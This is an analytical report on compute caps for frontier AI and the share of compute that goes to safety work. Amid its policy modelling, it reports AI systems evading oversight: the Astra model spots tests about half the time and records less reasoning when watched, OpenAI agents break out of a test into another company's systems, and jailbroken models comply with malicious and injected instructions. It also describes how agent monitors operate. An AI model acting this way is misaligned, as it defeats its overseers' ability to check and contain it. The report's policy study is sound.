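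Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time. They conclude that if research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that agents will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

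The paper tests one of the model's predictions by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen 2.5, since training methods hardly vary within each family. More compute lengthened the time horizon at a fairly steady rate, with some levelling off among the largest sizes. The paper doesn't treat evidence from two families as decisive.

A bigger objection is that the main model treats compute as the only input to research. Compute, the number of researchers and time horizons all grew together over these years, so the historical trend cannot show which input mattered. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute, but many supporters of ceilings fear that they could.

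### The elasticity of research pace

A common middle position treats both labour and compute as important. The *elasticity* of research pace to compute is the percentage by which the pace changes when compute changes by 1%. If ε is the elasticity:

relative pace = (new research compute ÷ old research compute)^ε

Suppose a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute, the total in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, to 15%. If the elasticity of research pace with respect to compute is one half, the company keeps √(15/66), or about 48%, of its previous pace. The table also includes the 5% share left by the AI Futures Project's August proposal.

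| Elasticity | Pace with 15% for research | Pace with 5% for research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 14% |
| 1 | 23% | 8% |

These percentages are relative to the pace the company would have had without the cap. Its research allowance would still grow with its total compute.

At 48% of normal pace, a company loses just over half a year of progress each year, so it falls a full year behind after about 23 months. The AI Futures Project also estimates a delay of about a year for a 15% cap that starts in January 2027. Under the simple formula, a company capped from that date would be a year behind by the end of 2028.

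The group's estimate comes from a more detailed model. A July note by METR (2026) compares the model's treatment of labour and compute to the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for goods that need more than one input. In that function, output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed power. A given percentage cut in compute therefore has the same proportional effect on output however scarce compute becomes.

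Other assumptions matter as much as the formula. In modelling its August proposal, the AI Futures Project assumed that safety research would produce capability gains equivalent to another 5% of compute. In the table's terms, that raises the pace from 28% to 39% at an elasticity of one half. The group's members also disagree about when AI will fully automate coding, with median estimates from 2027 to 2030, so a cap that starts in January 2027 could come just before the acceleration it is meant to slow, or years before.

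The AI Futures Project's one-year delay and Whitfill and colleagues' four-year delay are forecasts for different limits, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the AI Futures Project expects AI systems to do more and more of the research as they improve, while Whitfill and colleagues' model doesn't allow for that to help.

### Does compute or labour limit AI research?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly to assist people. METR was confident that faster growth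 in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

If more research labour can speed up progress this much, a shortage of labour had been limiting it. That counts against models in which only compute matters. METR also saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

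Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

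The finding also doesn't show that Anthropic could have done the same with less compute. Its AI assistants run on chips, and Dean and Larsen would count the compute the assistants use for capabilities research towards the cap. A capped company would have to divide its allowance between experiments and the AI systems that design them. If AI did all the research labour, halving research compute could halve both the labour and the compute available for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model with constant returns to scale, the pace of research would then halve too, which is an elasticity of 1. A cap on research compute could therefore become more effective as AI takes over research.

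Estimates of what labour alone can do are mostly informed guesses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses how Mythos, an Anthropic model, affects the company's staff. Its guess is that making everyone work four times faster would make AI progress only 1.75 times faster, which implies an exponent of about 0.4 for labour. If compute accounts for the other 0.6, the cut from 66% to 15% would leave 41% of the pace, not far from the 48% above.

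By October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model claimed in informal polls to be about 12 times as productive. With the same exponent, that would make progress 2.7 times as fast, near the top of METR's range. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

China provides a rough check on the elasticity. With a sixteenth of the US compute and an elasticity of one half, Chinese laboratories would progress at a quarter of the US pace and fall another nine months behind every year. Their lag of only six to seven months doesn't fit this pace, unless the compute gap is very recent or much of their progress comes from elsewhere. ChinaTalk estimates that borrowing halves their lag, which suggests the second explanation is at least partly right.

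No developer has yet cut its research compute by three quarters and reported the result, and an elasticity that describes small changes may not hold for a cut that large. METR's note also considers a more general function in which one input can be a poor substitute for another. If researchers are a poor substitute for experiments, a deep cut in compute would leave many of them waiting for results, and progress would slow by more than the table suggests.

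### What a regulator could do about erosion

A regulator could lower the cap as algorithms improve. Dividing it each year by the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows would hold effective compute constant, but officials would have to know that factor. If they assumed it was 3 and it was actually 6, effective compute would still double every year.

The cap would also soon become hard to enforce. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, it would fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years at g = 3, or 1.1 years at g = 60. At that level, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would be enough for a full run, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett (2026) warns that if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model, compute limits would probably become unworkable.

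He therefore thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research. Officials might track the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them about their work. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips. It would also fail if states refused access to secret programmes or if AI systems could do the research themselves.

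Capping research compute as a whole deals with the source of the erosion more directly and would also cover most of the redirection from pretraining to reasoning. Its main weakness is the need to separate capabilities research from everything else. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company limited to 15% might use 21%, and at an elasticity of one half its pace would rise from 48% to 56%. Innovations that need little compute would also continue. Judging by Barnett's list, many could come from university groups with eight chips, which a cap on frontier companies would not cover.

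Tying the limit to measured capability avoids the need to estimate g. Such a limit would count gains from better algorithms, reasoning and tools, as long as the tests allowed the model to use them. But a model could stay below a limit on its overall score and still be unusually good at something dangerous. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall ability predicted and worse on one involving images. The scale is also least certain at the top, because few models have done well on the hardest tests.

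Testing also comes late, because officials can measure a model only after someone has trained it. Barnett argues that by then it may be impossible to prove to other states that every copy has been deleted. To stop such a model from being built, a regulator would have to predict its abilities before training began, and planned compute is still one of the few things an inspector can check at that stage.

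## How much compute goes to safety work, and what happens to it when budgets tighten?

A cap on a developer's research compute also limits its safety work, because the people who study a model's risks use the same chips as the people who make it more capable. Managers must decide how much compute each group loses. Their choice depends partly on what the safety compute is for, since a developer can postpone a research project much more easily than it can stop checking how people use its models.

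### Five kinds of safety cost

**Safety research** includes alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). Its size isn't fixed, so a developer can double or halve it from one quarter to the next. Some projects are cheap. In one that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine AI agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a safety problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, less than 1% of the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run. Other projects need their own training runs. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to deliberately train misaligned models and check that the company's techniques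 would detect them.

**Evaluation before release** takes closer to a fixed amount of work per model, because testers must check for dangerous abilities whether a thousand or a billion people will use the model. A smaller model takes less compute per test but needs many of the same tests. More testing doesn't always show whether a model is safe. 80,000 Hours describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. About half the time, Astra identified that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

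**Misuse classifiers** check customers' requests and the model's answers, so the compute they use grows with the number of customers. A classifier that reads everything and has a tenth of the main model's parameters adds about 10% to the compute for each token. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, classifiers use about 19% as much compute as customer inference.

**Agent monitoring** grows with the amount of work AI systems do inside a company. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. One system screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another reviewed the records and flagged one or two in every thousand. About 50 urgent cases a week went to human reviewers.

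A safer design may also be less efficient. A company's accounts rarely show the lost efficiency, because the chips still do ordinary work but achieve less. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began to run model-written code in stronger isolation and cut more of its risky workloads off from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

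Leaving out that last cost, a developer's safety compute over a year is roughly:

safety compute = R + m × E + c × S + a × A

R is the compute for safety research, m is the number of new models, and E is the compute to evaluate each one. S is inference for customers, A is inference by monitored agents, and c and a are the overheads of the classifiers and monitors, respectively. A developer short of compute can lower R immediately. It can also lower m by releasing fewer models, and c and a by checking less thoroughly.

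### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Within research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations among the work Anthropic counted as safety.

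Some press reports misread these figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which is a different use of compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% to be the share of research compute used by AI-driven work. Infobae and The Indian Express describe the 12% as safety's share of the compute for AI-led research, which is probably right. If AI-led research took a quarter of all research compute, safety's share of the rest would have been only 4%, given 6% overall.

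The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety research takes a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, research with little effect on capabilities takes 4% of total compute, which is also about 6% of research compute.

Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. The Indian Express explains that the company counted compute as capabilities work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Compute also understates the safety effort, because some safety research relies more on people than on chips. But one week is a short sample, and a large training run in that week would have lowered safety's share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

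OpenAI's best-known figure is for monitoring. In August 2026, it estimated that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, with large differences between workloads. That is much less than 20% of all OpenAI's compute. For example, if a fifth of a company's compute went to monitored inference, the system would add 4% to the total. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the added compute.

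The system works in stages. Small detectors look at the model's internal activity at every token it generates. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The overhead of such a system is roughly:

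overhead = d + q × k

Here d is the cost of the detectors, q is the share of activity they escalate, and k is the cost of investigating activity relative to the cost of producing it. With invented values of 1%, 2% and 10, the overhead is 21%. If the developer escalated half as much, the overhead would fall to 11%. A company under a tight cap could make that saving by changing one setting, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

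In September, OpenAI's research chief spoke of moving 5 to 10% of compute towards safety. That is a change in allocation, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a total.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

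OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, rather than 20% of its compute each year. If the company's compute tripled every year, the promised amount would be under 7% of the total after one year and just over 2% after two. The promise set no schedule. OpenAI also promised the compute for the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected many teams to contribute, so the new team had no clear claim to all of it.

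Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 5% a year for four years, 20% every year, or very little until the last year. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

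Five sources told Kahn that the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, whom the company soon rehired. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in reply and said safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about controlling future ones. That summer Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company, a much broader category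 than the original commitment covered. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI remained.

Kahn's sources were anonymous. They described only one team's allocation, and OpenAI could have counted other teams' alignment work towards the pledge. Still, the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike supported part of it under his own name.

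OpenAI's compute was growing quickly during this period, so a shrinking budget can't explain the refusals. Safety researchers had to compete for chips every quarter against teams with products to launch, and the pledge contained no number they could hold managers to. A legal cap on compute would make that competition harder.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute. It uses 4 for safety research and 2 to evaluate two new models, which together match Anthropic's 6%. Capabilities research takes 90, including 20 used by agents. Monitoring those agents takes the remaining 4, at OpenAI's overhead of 20%. A cap then cuts the total to 50. Only the 6% and the 20% come from disclosures, and the other figures are illustrative.

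| Use of research compute | Before the cap | Everything halved | Evaluation fixed, safety research absorbs the cost | Safety research and evaluation protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring of agents | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Capabilities research | 90 | 45 | 45 | 42.1 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If a developer halves all its compute budgets, it has half as much compute to evaluate its models, so it must either run fewer tests on each or release one model instead of two.

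If the developer evaluates both models in full and still keeps 45 units for capabilities, safety research falls by three quarters. The result is worse if the developer responds to the cap by building several smaller models, because evaluating four models at one unit each would put the total at 51, over the cap, even with no safety research.

Protecting safety research and evaluation takes little compute from capabilities research, which gets 42.1 units instead of the 45 it would get under equal cuts, about 6% less. With an elasticity of one half, capabilities research proceeds at 68% of its pre-cap pace, compared with 71% under equal cuts. The difference is small because safety research and evaluation start with a small share of the budget. A developer that began with 25 units of safety research and evaluation would have to set aside half of its capped budget to protect them.

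The example treats a cut in compute as a cut in safety work. The damage would be smaller for projects that rely mostly on people, and larger for work like the Superalignment team's, which was already short of chips. AI-led safety research also depends heavily on compute, so safety teams will probably be less protected from a cap as AI takes over more of the research.

### Do developers short of compute do less safety work?

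Chinese developers are the obvious test case, and DeepSeek's models have done badly in American safety evaluations. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

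These tests measure how the models behave, which is only indirect evidence of how much compute DeepSeek spent on safety. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips, so it isn't a disinterested judge of Chinese models. The comparison is further complicated because Chinese rules require developers to control political content, and American misuse tests don't measure that work.

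Open release is another possible explanation for DeepSeek's weak refusals, but it doesn't excuse them, because the American models that CAISI evaluated included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. Open release does limit what a developer can do about misuse afterwards. Users can run DeepSeek's models without a misuse classifier, so the safeguards have to be in the model itself, and users can remove those with further training.

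In the Future of Life Institute's safety index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, DeepSeek and Z.ai a D, and Alibaba a D−. Scarce compute doesn't explain the low grades very well, since xAI and Meta had enormous numbers of chips and also received a D. Nor does company age, since Anthropic is only two years older than DeepSeek and xAI, and Meta is much older than all of them.

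The grades also partly reflect how much a company discloses. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invites companies to describe their safety practices and says the expert panel will consider their answers. A developer that does safety work without publishing it or completing the survey could get a lower grade than it deserves.

Scarce compute could still harm safety research by leaving a developer too far behind to study the most capable models. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's safety strategy, makes this argument for staying close to the frontier and warns that the company would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it couldn't find enough compute. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument also applies mainly to a developer that is short of compute while its rivals are not. If a cap limited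 all developers, the frontier would move more slowly, and safety researchers would have longer to study each generation of models.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a tight budget. The low grades for xAI and Meta suggest that a company's priorities matter more than its supply of chips, but eight companies are too few to prove it. A better test would be to compare one developer's safety work before and after a large cut in its compute.

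### What the pauses of 2026 freed

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic come closer to such a test, and they seem to have helped safety work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment as it moved its work into more secure computing environments.

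Most of the freed compute, however, went elsewhere in the company. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security environments because it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those for other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had used about a quarter of the compute in the analysis and that the total fell by about 2%. Some of the work on other models may have been safety research, but the figures don't separate it from capabilities research.

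Constantin reports that Anthropic had seen no need to slow down in August, but by 30 November it had transferred dozens of staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to security, alignment and monitoring, and was raising that number to well over 100. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was reviewing its training data to improve alignment. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes the transferred staff as technical employees, so many of them could probably do useful safety work fairly soon. Such a transfer may matter more than extra compute for research that depends more on people than on chips.

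Both companies chose to slow down when they could afford to. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before it announced its delay, and WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A single day's price has many causes, but investors didn't punish the company. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard.

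Both companies held back some of their capabilities work but didn't have to give up chips or cut their budgets, so staff and compute sat idle until managers found other uses for them. A cap on capabilities research would have a similar effect, and IFP's pacing proposal depends on that effect. A cap on total compute wouldn't free any chips, and safety teams would have to compete for the compute that remained.

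## Should safety work count under the ceiling, be exempt, or have a guaranteed share?

A regulator that limits compute can count safety work towards the limit, exempt it, or require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for it. The choice changes what a manager gains by moving chips from one team to another.

Counting safety work under the ceiling is the easiest rule to enforce, because officials need to measure only the total. But the capabilities team then loses every chip that the safety team uses. At an elasticity of one half, a developer with 45 units of compute for capabilities research slows that research by only about 1% if it gives one unit to its safety team. A careless rival avoids even that slowdown, so the rule puts careful developers at a disadvantage, which Fist and colleagues warn against. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey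 and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for measuring compute, partly to avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks.

An exemption removes that drawback but gives developers a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety work. Suppose a rule limits capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute, and the company uses another 5% for capabilities research that it calls safety work. At the same elasticity, its capabilities research speeds up by about 15%. Casper and colleagues also want rules that are harder to game, and a broad exemption would make them easier to game.

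How well an exemption works depends on what the ceiling limits. If it limits the size of a training run, safety researchers who train a model above the limit to study it have still built the model the ceiling was supposed to prevent. An exemption does less harm under a ceiling on capabilities research, provided that the exempt work doesn't make models much more capable.

A minimum share protects safety teams from the kind of quarterly competition for chips that OpenAI's Superalignment team kept losing. Britain's energy regulator similarly protects research allowances for electricity networks. But a developer can meet the target with whatever work uses the most chips. A quarter of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026 would be $12.5 billion, while Anthropic's project with nine AI agents used $18,000 of compute. A company that ran out of good ideas could repeat old tests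 or run its experiments on larger models than necessary. The AI Futures Project would let companies donate compute to outside safety non-profits, which would put some of the surplus to better use.

### Why the line is hard to draw

Much safety research also makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method because they wanted models to follow people's intentions, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Evaluations also serve both purposes, since a test of how well a model can hack also shows engineers which skills to improve.

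The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. It also points out that a regulator will know less about any project than the company running it does, so a company can usually find a plausible safety reason for work it wanted to do anyway.

Because Dean and Larsen count mixed work as capabilities research, their cap exempts only safety research that has little effect on capabilities. This makes it harder to relabel capabilities research as safety research, but it also discourages methods that make a model safer and more capable, which companies would adopt most willingly. Dean and Larsen don't think the exact definition matters much, as long as nobody can use exempt compute to improve capabilities greatly.

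### Publish the work, or audit it

The AI Futures Project proposes two ways to enforce a minimum share. It prefers requiring companies to publish what they do with their safety compute, so that nobody has to judge the purpose of every experiment. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could then focus on checking that companies had published the work.

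Requiring companies to publish everything would also make some safety research less useful. Companies wouldn't want to use their latest code and algorithms in experiments if they had to reveal them, so their safety teams might study older or simpler systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish all results but allow agreed exceptions for code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any progress on capabilities was still published.

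Foreign rivals could read the published work too, and any capabilities results in it would give Chinese developers more to copy. The deterrent is also weaker for a company so far ahead that its rivals can't make much use of its results.

The alternative is for auditors to check that the compute goes to safety research and estimate the *spillover*, meaning how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its frontier models. This keeps the research private, but the auditors have to predict how valuable an idea will be before anyone has used it. A simple formula shows how their estimate would matter:

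effective capabilities compute = C + ρ × S

C is the share of compute for capabilities research, S is the share for safety research, and ρ is the capabilities spillover from each unit of safety compute. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which customers get 70% of compute, safety research gets 25% and capabilities research gets 5%. It assumes that spillover from safety research is worth another 5% to capabilities, so ρ is 0.2 and effective capabilities compute (C + ρS) is 10%. If auditors found that ρ was 0.4, a regulator who wanted to keep that total at 10% while leaving C at 5% would have to halve S to 12.5%.

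Under the example, a company like the one in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure would increase safety research from 4% of its compute to 25% and cut capabilities research from 66% to 5%. The example's three shares also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for the 7% of chips that sit idle in the sample. A regulator would have to leave idle chips out of the total and decide whether misuse classifiers count as part of serving customers.

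The AI Futures Project would start safety work at a trial share of about 5%. Officials would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress, then raise the share to perhaps 25%. During the trial, they would also have to raise the customers' minimum share from 70% to about 90%. Otherwise, the company could use 25% of its compute for capabilities research. At an elasticity of one half, that research would run at 62% of its uncapped pace, compared with 28% if it got 5% of the compute.

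### Verified disclosures

Any rule based on shares of compute needs a trustworthy account of how companies use their chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should set up such accounts before anyone agrees on a limit. Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no hidden chips. Lifland thinks even a rule about which models a company may use in research depends on these checks, because the company could run a forbidden model on hidden chips.

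Dean and Larsen's version has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. Research jobs also have their code and data attached, along with links to any AI agent that started them and any further jobs they started. Entries for inference record the model and the number of tokens. They also include a transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep one.
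2. The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much compute was idle. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its chip conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classed as having little effect on capabilities. Projects that use more compute are more likely to appear in the sample.
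4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample would catch large-scale relabelling much better than small-scale relabelling. If a fraction f of the exempt compute is really capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appears among 30 is:

1 − (1 − f)^30

The chance that the audit sample includes a mislabelled project is about 96% if a tenth of the exempt compute is mislabelled, but only 45% if a fiftieth is. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

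Dean and Larsen think the basic scheme is too weak to stop a company determined to cheat. Even under stronger auditing, they expect a 6% error. If that is a share of total compute, it is more than the 4% that goes to safety research in their sample, so a company could overstate its safety work by more than half and stay within the error. The same error would matter much less for a 25% share. In the blog version of their proposal, they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

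Dean and Larsen also worry about cheating that involves no outright lie. Staff could classify borderline projects in whichever way suited the company, or the company could have capabilities work done on compute it doesn't own. They want each disclosure to state that neither is happening. The disclosures would start as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move into financial reports or another channel with serious legal liability. *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, an online forum post, goes further, proposing criminal penalties for executives who underreport.

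Physical measurements could help with part of the audit. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to a GPU and trained a detector only on permitted work, namely inference and idle time. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording in which the chip was training a model, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. If the operator secretly trained a model while the detector was being fitted to permitted work, the detector could miss later training without any sign of a problem.

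Such a detector could check whether chips reserved for customers were running inference. It couldn't distinguish safety training runs from capabilities training runs, so auditors would still need the code, the data and the published results.

### Gan's model: who should give up the compute?

More compute for safety has to come from either serving customers or capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a preprint by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, compares the two options in a mathematical model.

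The model follows one company from the point where AI can automate all coding to the point where it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company divides its compute among three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capabilities research, s is the share for safety research and i is the share for customers. Gan starts with 50%, 5% and 45%. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at this pace:

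dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. The function φ(F) measures how much research speeds up as models improve, and it rises tenfold by the end. The exponent ε is the elasticity of research pace with respect to compute, which Gan sets at one half. If the company halves the share of compute for capabilities research, it finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. This delay of 4.1 months would be 7.5 months if total compute didn't grow. Growth shortens the delay because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

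Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 0.05)]

At the starting safety share of 5%, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something just by studying the models it already runs. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns. Compared with a 5% share, a 10% share speeds up learning by about a fifth and a 25% share by about 62%. The constant σ is 0.086 a month.

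The *hazard* is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the risk from each month spent with models of a given ability. The term k(F) is the risk from each gain in ability, however quickly it comes. Slower progress increases exposure to the monthly risk and leaves the risk from each gain unchanged. Safety knowledge reduces both. At the starting share, the company learns enough to halve the hazard in about eight months. If H is the total hazard added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is:

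P = 1 − e^(−H)

A regulator in the model tries to minimize P without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. It must also limit customers' losses. Gan values their service by the square root of their compute multiplied by the quality of the AI model, so each chip taken from customers reduces that value more than the one before. In the main case, customers may lose up to 11.5% of the service they would have had during the 18 months. If all the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, their share of compute falls from 45% to 35.2%, and the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8%.

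Taking a chip from capabilities research instead of from customers reduces hazard by about 25% more, because safety researchers have longer to learn before each new level of ability. But it also delays the end of the period, when the company no longer needs chips for capabilities research and can give them to customers. If customers could use all of those chips, they would lose so much from the delay that taking compute directly from them would reduce hazard by about a third more for the same loss of service. If they could use none of the freed chips, taking compute from capabilities research would be better by a similar margin.

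Customers are the better source of extra safety compute if their share of compute after the period ends is above 63.5%. If it is lower, capabilities research should contribute too. Customers would get 95% if they could use every freed chip and 45% if they could use none.

This threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. If capabilities research starts with 65% of compute, the threshold rises to 97.4%, so research should contribute whatever customers can use. The threshold rises to 239.9% if the value of extra service to customers declines faster than a square root implies, and drops to 42.9% if it declines more slowly.

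Gan applies the model to Anthropic's accounts, which show that paying customers received at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more is above the 64% research share at which capabilities research becomes the cheaper source in every case. But the remainder also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share that goes to capabilities research could be below 64%. The result still gives some support to proposals that take compute from capabilities research rather than from customers.

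### When to spend it

Timing matters a lot in the model. Under the rules in the table, all the extra compute comes from customers, and capabilities research keeps its 50%.

| Share of compute for safety research | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until capability is 30% of the way to the end, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

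Spending early works better because knowledge gained in the first months lowers the risk for the rest of the period. It also takes less service away from customers, since the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best schedule cuts it to about 14%. At this level of lost service, also allowing cuts to capabilities research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

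The AI Futures Project recommends the opposite order, starting near 5% and building up. It worries that companies will misuse the compute before auditors know how to supervise it, whereas Gan assumes that regulators can see and enforce every share. A regulator could follow both recommendations by running the 5% trial now, before AI automates all coding, and then starting the critical period with a large share.

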